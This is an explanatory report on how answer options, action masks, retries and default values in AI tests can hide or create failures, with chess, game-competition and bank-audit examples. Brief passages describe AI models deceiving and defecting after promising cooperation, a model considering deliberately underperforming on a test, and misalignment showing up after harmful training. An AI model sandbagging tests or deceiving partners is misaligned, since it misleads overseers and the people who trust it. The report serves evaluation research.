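| Forced political opinions | Hid the models' neutrality and created opinions | The models are all from 2023 |
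| MMLU with options | May have hidden gaps in recall | Some open-ended questions referred to missing options |
| Sycophancy and bias with options | Exposed or created lower scores | A different method scored each format |
| Map-reduce without options for the workers | Created part of the loss for four of five models | Restoring the options also changed the instructions |
| Asthma case with letters, three models | Created a failure | One case, written for the study |
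| Ketoacidosis without lab results | Letters hid the conditions in the advice, and judging free text by letter created apparent failures | Free-text and letter answers came from separate runs |
| Code-like replies after harmful training | Exposed misalignment that chat showed less often | The rate depends on the model and the judge |

The sycophancy result is the hardest to interpret because the relevant score depends on how people use the model. If someone asks "I think the tax should go up. Do you agree, yes or no?", the choice is much like the one in the test, so the lower score is the relevant one. If a user asks for a discussion of the tax, the open-ended score is probably a better guide, provided the judge is right about what counts as sycophantic. A tester could check the judge fairly easily by having people grade about a hundred of the open-ended replies.

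## Does choosing only among legal actions hide a failure to follow rules?

Games are a good place to study what happens to rule-breaking when an agent can choose only among legal actions, because a short program can check whether a move in a game like chess is legal. Failures are harder to establish in medicine. Whether an asthma attack needs the emergency department is partly a matter of opinion, so a clinician can disagree with a benchmark's verdict that a model failed.

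### One illegal move, four records

In a chess position from a common opening, each side has made three moves and it is White's turn, with 37 legal moves available. White cannot castle, which means moving the king and a rook at the same time, because a bishop still stands between them. Suppose a model gives castling a probability of 0.50, capturing a pawn with the knight 0.20, all other legal moves 0.20 and all other illegal moves 0.10. Its first choice is therefore illegal, and how that choice is recorded depends on how the tester set up the game.

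| Arrangement | What happens | What the game record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | The software removes castling before the choice | The knight captures the pawn |
| Legal moves listed in the prompt | The model sees that castling is not on the list and probably picks something else | Probably a legal move |
| Free moves with retries | The software rejects castling and asks again | A legal move, with the failed attempt in a separate log if anyone keeps one |
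| Free moves with forfeit | The game ends | A loss |

An action mask limits a model to legal moves, much as a grammar limits it to valid tokens. The legal moves have a total probability of 0.40, so rescaling raises the knight capture from 0.20 to 0.20 / 0.40 = 50%. Most good players would also make this move, and the record contains no sign that the model put 60% of its probability on illegal moves.

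If the prompt lists the legal moves, the model can still try to castle when castling is illegal. But it no longer has to work out which moves are legal, so a legal choice shows only that it can pick from a list. A forfeit makes the violation hardest to miss, but the tester doesn't learn how the model would have played the rest of the game. A forfeit also looks the same as a checkmate unless the results table gives a reason for each loss.

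### Chess with and without a list of legal moves

In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), 13 language models played chess against each other, some with a list of legal moves and some without. In a separate test, the models each chose one move in each of the same 1,000 positions. The table gives the share of choices that were legal and the share that the chess program Stockfish ranked among the top three moves.

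| Model | Legal, with list | Legal, without list | Top three, with list | Top three, without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.8% | 64.2% | 24.9% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
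| Seed-Coder-8B | 59.3% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

Qwen3-8B is the clearest case of a list hiding a failure. It follows the rules 96% of the time when given a list of legal moves, but nine out of ten of its moves are illegal without one. Its choices from the list were also no better than those of a program that picked legal moves at random, which chose one of the top three moves 14.8% of the time.

A more direct test supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues named a square on the board and asked which piece stood there and where it could legally go. Qwen3-8B identified the piece in 36% of cases, and only 14% of the moves it listed were legal. These questions measure knowledge of the rules without requiring the model to play well, and they are easy to add to a test.

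The list of legal moves hid almost nothing for o3, because o3 nearly always chose legal moves without it. Seed-Coder-8B failed to choose a legal move 41% of the time even with the list, so a list constrains a model much less than a mask does. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 would presumably do better. The gap between the two columns is therefore more useful as a reason to run both tests than as a guide to any current model.

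How well a model follows the required format is a poor guide to how well it follows the rules of chess. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B on chess. When it played without a list of legal moves, all of its replies were readable, but 30.7% of its attempted moves were illegal. The software could not extract a move from 51.1% of o3's attempts, possibly because long reasoning sometimes hit the token limit, but only 1.6% of its attempts were readable and illegal. About 97% of o3's readable moves were therefore legal (47.3 / 48.9), yet a ranking by format errors would place it below the Qwen model.

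### What retries and forfeits do to the results

During games, a model that failed to give a legal move could retry up to five times before it forfeited. If the chess-trained model failed independently on 30.7% of attempts, it would fail six times in a row only about once in 1,200 turns (0.307⁶ ≈ 0.0008). Anyone who saw only the moves played would then see no sign of failure in most of its games, even though the software had rejected almost a third of its attempts.

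But failures are evidently not independent. Of 1,218 games, 31.1% ended because a model could not produce a legal move, and only 25.2% ended in checkmate. A model that has misread a position is likely to misread it again on a retry, and some weaker models failed on most attempts anyway.

With so many forfeits, a rating from these games partly measures whether a model can produce a legal move at all. The random player is in effect an agent with no understanding of chess behind a perfect action mask. It picks from the legal moves its software supplies, so it cannot break a rule, and most of its wins came from opponents who forfeited. It ended with a rating of 1524, above Qwen3-235B (1483, a difference within the margin of error) and Qwen3-8B (1335), both of which had the list of legal moves.

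### Does the list change how a model thinks?

Liu and colleagues suspect that the list also makes models reason less. The position in the castling example comes from their paper. With the list, Qwen3-235B replied with a pawn move and no explanation. With only the board, it compared five candidate moves in writing and chose to develop a bishop, which the researchers consider the better move. They report the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.

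This is plausible because, without a list of legal moves, a model has to work out where each piece can go and may notice threats and opportunities along the way. A list makes the question look like multiple choice, so the model may skip that work.

The evidence for an effect on the quality of play is weak, however. The researchers support it with examples, but in the test of 1,000 positions Qwen3-235B found a top-three move more often with the list. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did slightly better without it, by about three percentage points each, a difference that chance could produce in a test of this size. GPT-4.1 also did better without the list (28.7% compared with 25.0%) in a version of the test that prohibited written reasoning, so skipped reasoning can hardly explain that result.

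The written analysis can also reveal errors that the final move doesn't. Qwen3-235B's analysis marked down capturing the pawn with the knight on the grounds that Black's queen could recapture, but one of Black's own pawns blocks the queen. The model's choice therefore rested partly on an illegal reply, although its final move was legal. None of the four arrangements would have recorded this error, because they check only the move. If a list of legal moves leads the model to answer with just a move, the only evidence of the error is lost too.

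### Four games with four ways of handling invalid moves

A competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference shows how much the handling of invalid actions can affect what a test reports. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, describe 944 agents from 76 teams that played four games:

- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide 20 troops among three fields.
- Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate find the team's words on a board. The clue may not give away a word on the board.
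- Secret Mafia, in which six players with hidden roles discuss and vote on whom to eliminate.
- A three-player version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player repeatedly chooses to cooperate with or defect against each of the others.

The last column gives the share of games in the final stage with at least one recorded error.

| Game | What happens after an invalid action | Games with an error |
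|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then the player loses | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue ends the game at once | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player, and the software silently corrects some other errors | 50.3% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The software replaces the action with "cooperate" | 0% |

These rates count both replies the software couldn't read and readable moves that broke the rules. Most Colonel Blotto errors were unreadable replies (114, compared with 11 illegal troop allocations), while every recorded Codenames error was a readable clue that broke the rules. In Secret Mafia, 45 errors were attempts to protect players who were already out of the game, which suggests the agent had lost track of who was still playing.

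The zero rate for the prisoner's dilemma is the least informative figure in the table. *MINDGAMES* attributes it partly to the simple choice between two actions and partly to the automatic replacement, which would have kept the rate at zero no matter how badly the agents played.

The Odyssean team's entry in the division for small models lost 77 of its 79 Colonel Blotto games through its own invalid moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same entry played 152 games with no recorded errors. It may really have made fewer errors there, since the required format is easier, but the record would look the same if it had not.

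### Could a confused agent look cooperative?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Players can send messages at the start of each round, and then they submit a decision about each opponent in square brackets.

Suppose an agent writes "I will defect against both of them" but leaves out the brackets. The software records that it cooperated with both. If the other two cooperated, the agent gets 6 points instead of the 10 it would have earned by defecting. The other players respond to the recorded moves, so they may start to trust an agent that had tried to exploit them.

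The effect on a measured cooperation rate is easy to calculate. Let $d$ be the share of decisions that the software replaces, and $c$ the share of valid decisions that are cooperative. Then

$$\text{recorded cooperation} = d + (1 - d)\,c$$

When invalid decisions are counted as cooperation, an agent that fails to give a valid decision 30% of the time and cooperates in 20% of its valid ones would have a recorded cooperation rate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%. An agent with the same failure rate that always tried to defect would appear to cooperate 30% of the time. In a safety test built on this game, poor formatting could therefore make an agent look more cooperative than it is.

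There is no evidence that this happened in the competition, though. *MINDGAMES* gives neither cooperation rates nor a count of how often the software used the default. It reports little about the agents' choices, but one team found that its trained agents tended to defect all the time. The organizers have published the full logs of 7,556 prisoner's dilemma games, including the literal text of invalid actions, so anyone could settle the question by counting the decisions without a valid entry and recalculating the cooperation rates excluding them.

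Choosing a different default wouldn't solve the problem. If the software entered "defect", confused agents would look hostile. Any default that is also a real move will look like the agent's choice. The game may need some move to continue, but the log can mark it as a replacement.

### Winning because the others broke the rules

Visible errors can distort the results too. In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked agent among the small models made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but an opponent made one in 129, and 61 ended in an opponent's forfeit. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a normal game takes 8 to 12. Many of these wins therefore came before players could deduce much about anyone's hidden role.

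A few bad agents can affect a whole ranking this way. The division ranked only seven agents, each game needs six players, and one of the seven made errors in 111 of its 132 games, so nearly every game must have included at least one agent that was likely to fail.

*MINDGAMES* calls this an error-survival confound and offers a rule of thumb for spotting it. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the typical terminated game ends before half its expected length, a high rank mainly shows that an agent can survive other agents' mistakes. The top agent deserved some credit, because making few errors is a real ability, but the ranking is a poor measure of skill at deception and deduction.

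An action mask would have removed this confound, and the organizers recommend handling invalid actions better in future rounds. But a mask would also have removed the evidence that half of the games contained a violation. Reporting both a ranking from masked play and a separate rate of invalid first attempts would avoid this tradeoff.

### Does training under a mask leave the rules unlearned?

So far, the mask or list has been used only during testing. If the mask is also used during training, the model may never need to learn the rules.

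The reason is visible in the gradient, the signal that tells each logit which way to move. When a model trains on examples of correct choices, the usual loss is $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct option $c$. For any other option $i$, the gradient with respect to its logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i$$

Training lowers a wrong option's logit in proportion to its probability $p_i$, so a wrong option with a high probability is lowered sharply. A mask sets $p_i$ to zero for every illegal option. The gradient for those options is then also zero, so the example does not directly train the model to avoid them.

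A chess model from October 2026 shows the effect. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a small transformer on games between people. It predicts each move in four parts, including the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. Badanin compared ordinary training with training that masked impossible parts, such as leaving a square that holds none of the player's own pieces. Both versions were tested on new games without a mask. The loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the moves people played, was 3.34 after ordinary training and 6.43 after training with the mask.

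The difference of 3.09 means that the masked model gave the actual moves about 22 times less probability on average ($e^{3.09} \approx 22$). If it had learned to rank the legal moves just as well, the whole gap would come from probability it put on illegal moves, leaving only about 5% for legal ones. Badanin concludes that the model never learned to suppress illegal moves by itself.

Badanin trained each version once, for 30 minutes, using a smaller model than the final one. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but longer training might have changed its size. For the final model, Badanin replaced the mask in training with a mild penalty for putting probability on impossible options. That model plays well, with an estimated rating of 1837 against a weakened version of Stockfish, but a chess library supplies the legal moves during play and the model only scores those. The rating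 therefore doesn't show how often the model would choose an illegal move without the library, and Badanin did not measure this.

### Removing the mask after training

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, tested how agents trained with a mask perform without it. The agents were small neural networks trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in two kinds of video game. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions, most of which are impossible at any given moment. In the MiniHack task, the agent must get through corridors and closed doors. The table gives the average score for their largest type of network.

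| Training | Craftax, exact mask | Craftax, no exact mask | MiniHack, exact mask | MiniHack, no exact mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Mask, plus learning to predict which actions are valid | 48.8 | 43.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

(The agents in the first row never used a mask, so both of their scores are the same.)

On MiniHack, all three agents scored 1.0 when those trained with the exact mask could use it. One of them mostly failed without the exact mask, but a tester who saw only the first scores would have had no reason to prefer one agent over another.

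The collapse may be somewhat exaggerated. The paper labels the second set of scores as results with predicted masks, meaning that the agent's own guesses about validity replaced the exact mask. But the agents in the middle row had never learned to make such guesses, and it isn't clear what was used instead. If an untrained predictor blocked useful actions at random, the score would fall for reasons unrelated to how well the agent knew the rules. The paper's other evidence is indirect, but it also suggests that the masked agents hadn't learned to tell valid actions from invalid ones. Their network activity was almost the same whether an action was valid or not, with a correlation of about 0.8 to 1.0. Learning to predict validity lowered the correlation to about 0.4.

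Training without a mask has costs of its own, and these are the paper's main subject. Early in training, an agent tries to go down stairs in many places where there are none. Each failure makes "descend" less likely, and because the same network parameters control the agent's behavior everywhere, the action also becomes less likely on a staircase the agent has yet to reach. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of the action at that staircase after $T$ training steps is at most

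$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ is a total that grows with every step that pushes the action down. In Craftax, the probability of descending when it was possible started at 1/43, or about 2.3%, and fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames. It took more than 100 million frames to get back above 1%. The agent had learned something, but it was the wrong rule. It avoided descending altogether, when it should have avoided descending only where there were no stairs.

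Allowing illegal actions in training therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the rules properly. The best results came from keeping the mask and training the network on a separate task, predicting which actions were valid. This agent scored 43.2 when its own predictions replaced the exact mask, close to the 43.9 scored by the agent trained without a mask.

The team that won three of the competition's games instead penalized its 8-billion-parameter language model for each step that broke a format or game rule in training. The software also ended the game and recorded the type of violation. The team's small-model entry then made no errors in 98 games of Colonel Blotto and gave illegal clues in 4 of 69 games of Codenames. The team changed many other things too, so its success can't be credited to the penalties alone.

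These results don't carry over directly to most language models with an enforced format, because such models have usually learned from ordinary text with no mask, and the developer adds the grammar later. The concern applies more to agents trained by reinforcement learning with the same filter they will later use. If a developer then relaxes the filter, or connects the agent to a tool without one, the agent may never have learned what the filter was blocking.

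### If the mask stays on

The failures a mask hides may not matter if the mask is part of the product. A chess app that scores only legal moves will never play an illegal one, so its users have no reason to care what the network would have done without the mask. For that kind of rule, the mask is a better safeguard than training because it works every time.

Restricting a model to legal actions requires an exact, up-to-date check at every step, however. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that a simulator can supply the list of valid actions, while a robot in the physical world may have no such source. A fixed schema can also be too crude. The team that came second among the small models in the same three games used constrained decoding and had its agent write code to check its clues, but the agent still gave illegal clues in 17 of 69 Codenames games. A schema can require a clue to be one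 word and a number, but blocking illegal clues also requires checking them against the words on the board.

A mask also doesn't correct the misunderstanding that led to the illegal choice. The model that tried to castle apparently treated its bishop as having moved. After the mask removes castling, the model chooses another move based on the same mistake, which might lose the game. Suppose an agent handling payments misreads a $1,500 invoice as $15,000 and tries to pay that amount, but a mask limits transfers to $10,000. The agent may well send $10,000, which is legal but still $8,500 too much. Logging the blocked first choice would give someone a chance to notice the mistake.

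Masks can cover more than basic legality. Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as invalid if it would lead to disaster, such as walking into lava, and a mask with a memory could limit an agent's daily spending. In both cases, a program can tell from information it already has whether the next action would break the rule. This is much harder when a rule depends on what a message means or why an agent is acting.

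In Secret Mafia, a mask that allows only legal actions could easily stop an agent from voting for a player who is already out, but it couldn't stop the agent from revealing its teammates in the discussion, where any sentence is legal. Several teams had to deal with this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, one team told GPT-5 to build trust by cooperating early and then defect. A mask would allow both moves in every round, even though defecting breaks a promise made in the chat.

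## When is a constrained test good evidence about a deployed system?

A constrained test is better evidence about how a system will behave after release if the system will still be under the same constraint.

### Four pairings of test and deployment

Suppose a bank wants to use a language model in two systems. One reads complaints and fills in a form with a "refund" field that accepts only "yes" or "no". The other is a chat assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds in its own words. The bank can test the model with fixed options or in free text.

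| | Form-filling system | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained test** | Shows how often the entries are right, if the prompt, schema and decoder match | Shows whether the model can pick out the right answer, but not what it will tell customers |
| **Free-text test** | Shows how the model handles a complaint when it can explain itself, but not what it enters when it can't | Shows what customers are likely to read, if the questions resemble theirs and the grading is sound |

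A free-text test can make the form-filling system look safer than it is. In free text, the model can write that a complaint doesn't include a receipt, and a grader would rightly pass that answer. On the form, the same model has to enter "yes" or "no". In Usman's tests, GPT-5.5's fabrication rate jumped from 2% to 100%, which shows how large this difference can be.

The opposite mismatch, using a constrained test for a chat assistant, can make the assistant look better at following rules than it is. Suppose the bank forbids staff to promise a refund before a manager approves it. A model that can only answer "yes" or "no" cannot make that promise, so it will pass the test whether or not it has learned the rule. In chat, it could break the rule in any sentence. The same problem has been measured in chess, where 96% of Qwen3-8B's moves were legal with a list and 10% without one.

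A test and a deployed system can both constrain the model's output and still differ. A multiple-choice test scored by letter is different from a JSON form, and two JSON forms can differ in whether the model may reason first or decline to answer. A free-text test can also differ from a free-text deployment, for example when the test uses exam questions with the options removed and the deployed system answers customers' messages.

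*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends making a test's prompt format, interaction style and difficulty as close to real use as practical. The bank should therefore test the complete system, since software between the user and the model can change the format, as it did when map-reduce dropped the answer options.

Gringras calls testing each configuration a minimum requirement. Across four safety benchmarks, the estimated reliability of a single combined score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That estimate is far too uncertain to support a decision on whether to release a model.

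### An audit of 200 questions

Suppose the bank tests its chat assistant on 200 questions about refunds, each with four options. Restricted-logit scoring marks 170 correct. The bank then asks the same questions in free text and gets 130 correct answers, 30 wrong ones, 25 refusals and 15 replies that its software can't use. (All these figures are invented.)

| Result | Calculation | Question it answers |
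|---|---|---|
| 85% | 170 / 200 | How often does the right option get the highest probability? |
| 80% | 160 / 200 | How often does the model give a valid answer in free text? |
| 81% | 130 / 160 | When it gives a valid answer, how often is it right? |
| 65% | 130 / 200 | How often does someone who asks get a right answer? |

For the bank's chat assistant, 65% is the most relevant figure. It multiplies the valid-answer rate by the accuracy among valid answers (0.80 × 0.8125), so refusals and unusable replies lower it about as much as wrong answers do. With only 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way.

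Reporting only the 85% and the 81% would make the two methods seem to agree, because the 81% leaves out 40 questions. One cybersecurity benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited similarly left unreadable severity ratings out of its average. When they gave those ratings the worst possible score instead, Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4% to 0%.

The 85% would be more relevant if the bank's 200 questions were about making toxins. A model that refuses such questions in chat may still be able to answer them, and someone who gets around its refusals could obtain the answers. Refusals can't lower a restricted-logit score, so in this case the score is better evidence of the model's knowledge (though listing the options also makes the right answer easier to recognize). According to the same International Network guidance, evaluators looking for the upper limit of a model's ability may need to change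 their prompts to reduce refusals.

### Which failures count as misbehavior?

Someone has to read the 25 refusals to judge whether they were appropriate. The assistant should probably refuse to help a customer claim a refund for something they never bought, but not refuse to explain how long a refund takes.

The 15 unusable replies probably have several causes. Suppose seven stopped at the token limit, four gave the right answer in words the extractor missed, three chose two options, and one advised the customer to report a genuine purchase as fraud. The fraud advice is clearly misbehavior, and the three double answers may be misunderstandings, but the other 11 result from the test's settings and software. Crediting the four missed answers would raise overall accuracy from 65% to 67%.

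Sometimes a badly written prompt causes nearly all the invalid answers in a test, and counting them as misbehavior would wrongly blame the model. The prompt for CyberMetric, another benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, showed the answer format as "ANSWER: X". Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, and two other models returned mostly empty replies. One of the two, Foundation-Sec, scored 1.0%, compared with a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models. When Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder, all the affected models gave valid answers.

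### Why the totals are not enough

The bank also needs to know which questions each method got right. The option scorer marked 30 questions wrong, and the model failed to answer 70 correctly in free text. If all 30 were among those 70, the scorer marked the other 40 correct. If none were, it marked all 70 correct. So the scorer marked between 40 and 70 questions correct that a customer would not get a right answer to.

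Both columns on the right of this table fit the bank's totals:

| Free-text result | Questions | Marked correct by option score, if the methods mostly agree | Marked correct by option score, if they often disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 130 | 130 | 110 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Refusal | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Unusable | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 170 |

If the methods disagree about whether the model is right on only 5 of the 160 questions with valid answers, the bank should concentrate on the refusals and unusable replies. If they disagree on 45, the option score is a poor guide even to how well the model does on the questions it answers.

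In both cases, the option score hides all 25 refusals. It marks five of them wrong, but they look like ordinary wrong answers.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can interpret the bank's results only if the report explains how the bank got them. The entries below are examples of what the report might disclose about the audit and the form-filling system.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
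| Prompt | The full text the model received, including the system prompt, chat template and any answer stem |
| Schema | None for chat; the form accepts "yes" or "no" and has no escape value |
| Decoder | No grammar for chat, an enforced grammar for the form; sampling settings, token limit and stop sequences for both |
| Extraction rule | A named judge model, with its prompt and version |
| Invalid answers | 25 refusals and 15 unusable replies, all included in the total and counted as not correct |
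| Retries | None in the audit; up to three for the form, which needed at least one on 12% of complaints |
| Defaults | The form enters "no" after the third failed retry, on 1% of complaints |

Without the last two rows, a customer whose complaint made the software fail four times would look like one whose claim was considered and rejected. These rows are easy to leave out because they describe ordinary error handling.

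Published benchmarks often leave many of their settings undocumented. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of eight benchmarks, 72 in all. The documentation didn't define 36 of them and contradicted the released software on another eight. None of the benchmarks documented its stop sequences.

One of the contradictions had a large effect on scores. CyberMetric's paper describes random sampling, but its released script in effect picks the most likely token each time. One model scored 57.2% with the paper's setting and 17.2% with the script's.

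### What guidance and software already record

Official guidance covers part of the list. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as voluntary and invited comments until the end of March.

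The International Network built on that draft in July. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and any model that judges it, along with the model version, provider, code version and relevant settings. Its examples of settings include prompt templates and scoring configurations, but not output schemas, retries or default values. The guidance mainly covers what models can do, and leaves tests of agents, refusals and behavioral tendencies, where hidden misbehavior matters most, to other documents.

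Software can already store most of the necessary data. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format for test results, along with tools that convert the logs of three widely used testing programs into that format. A record can include the prompt, output and score for every question and, for agents, the complete sequence of tool calls.

These files can show failures that an average hides. When Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests, they found that the Pythia models' official score of zero on one reasoning task came from empty replies. In their own runs, the models produced text but still scored low.

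Most records contain much less, however. Averaged over the 31 formats in the collection, only 23% of results include the sampling temperature, and the same share include the token limit. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of 50,461 results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, they required only the temperature and token limit. They also compared 180 combinations of model and benchmark that had results from both the developer and an outside tester. The developers' entries included none of the required settings, while the outside testers' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

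These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because much of the data comes from leaderboards and papers, and testers may have kept a record of settings that are missing from the database. But a reader who has only the published score can't use those records.

Testers also have good reasons not to publish every question and answer. Future models might train on them, and detailed answers about cyberattacks could help an attacker. Testers can avoid both problems by publishing the settings and counts and giving the full logs only to trusted reviewers.

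### What testers can afford to check

The six scoring checks depend partly on token probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide. A tester can instead send the same prompt repeatedly and count the refusals, but this is much less precise. If a model refuses 5% of the time, 20 attempts will contain no refusals about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It takes about 60 attempts without a refusal to rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

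Reading free text also takes time. At two minutes per reply, the bank could read all 200 replies in under seven hours, but reading replies to the 30,000 questions in RedSage-Bench would take 1,000 hours. A sensible compromise is to read every invalid reply, every reply on which the two methods disagree, and a random sample of the rest. If the bank's methods mostly agree, that means reading 45 replies plus the sample.

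Searching for keywords takes less work but is unreliable. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, searched the logs of agents doing cybersecurity tasks for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". They found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways, and some stop making progress without saying that they refuse. Gringras found that using a keyword search instead of a judge model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

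Judge models handle more varied wording but make errors of their own. Some of the judges that Dubois and colleagues tried continued the agent's task instead of grading it, much like the models that answered a quoted question instead of making a forecast. They recommend telling the judge clearly where the transcript begins and ends, asking it to cite the relevant passage, and including an "other" category, which also gives the judge an escape value for cases that don't fit.

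Even a fairly accurate judge can badly overcount rare failures. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are refusals, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the other replies. It will flag 9 real refusals and about 20 false ones, for a total of about 29 instead of 10. To estimate both error rates, people need to label some of the replies the judge flagged and some it didn't.

### What the log should keep

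Many of the failures in the bank's form-filling system will be visible only in the log. Suppose the final record for one complaint is `{"refund": "yes"}`. In its free-text draft, the model noted that the receipt had another customer's name on it. It then replied "I can't decide this without a matching receipt", which the validator rejected because it wasn't JSON. On the second attempt, the model returned that record. A reviewer with the whole log could find the problem in a minute, but a reviewer with only the final record would have no reason to look for it.

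To make this possible, the log should keep:

- the raw output, before any software removes reasoning or extracts an answer
- the text of every refusal and any refusal flag from the service
- every rejected attempt, with the validator's reason for rejecting it
- any free draft or reasoning that the service makes available
- a mark on every value that the software corrected or filled in by default

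In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also include the grader's input, scoring instructions and decision among the records reviewers need. Without these, they can't tell whether a mistake was the model's or the grader's.

They also give examples of what a pass or fail mark can leave out. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of a project both fail. OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test but then answered honestly, so its final answer showed no sign that it had considered this. For failures this serious, a few confirmed cases may justify action, so it makes sense to search broadly and tolerate some false alarms.

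Complaint logs contain personal information, so the bank would have to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. It could remove names and account numbers and still keep the refusals, rejected attempts and defaults.

A refusal that the decoder blocks at its first word cannot appear in any log. To look for such refusals, the bank could rerun one in every hundred complaints without the grammar and compare the free-text answer with the recorded entry. Some differences will come from chance or the changed prompt, so the bank should repeat both versions a few times before attributing a difference to the grammar.
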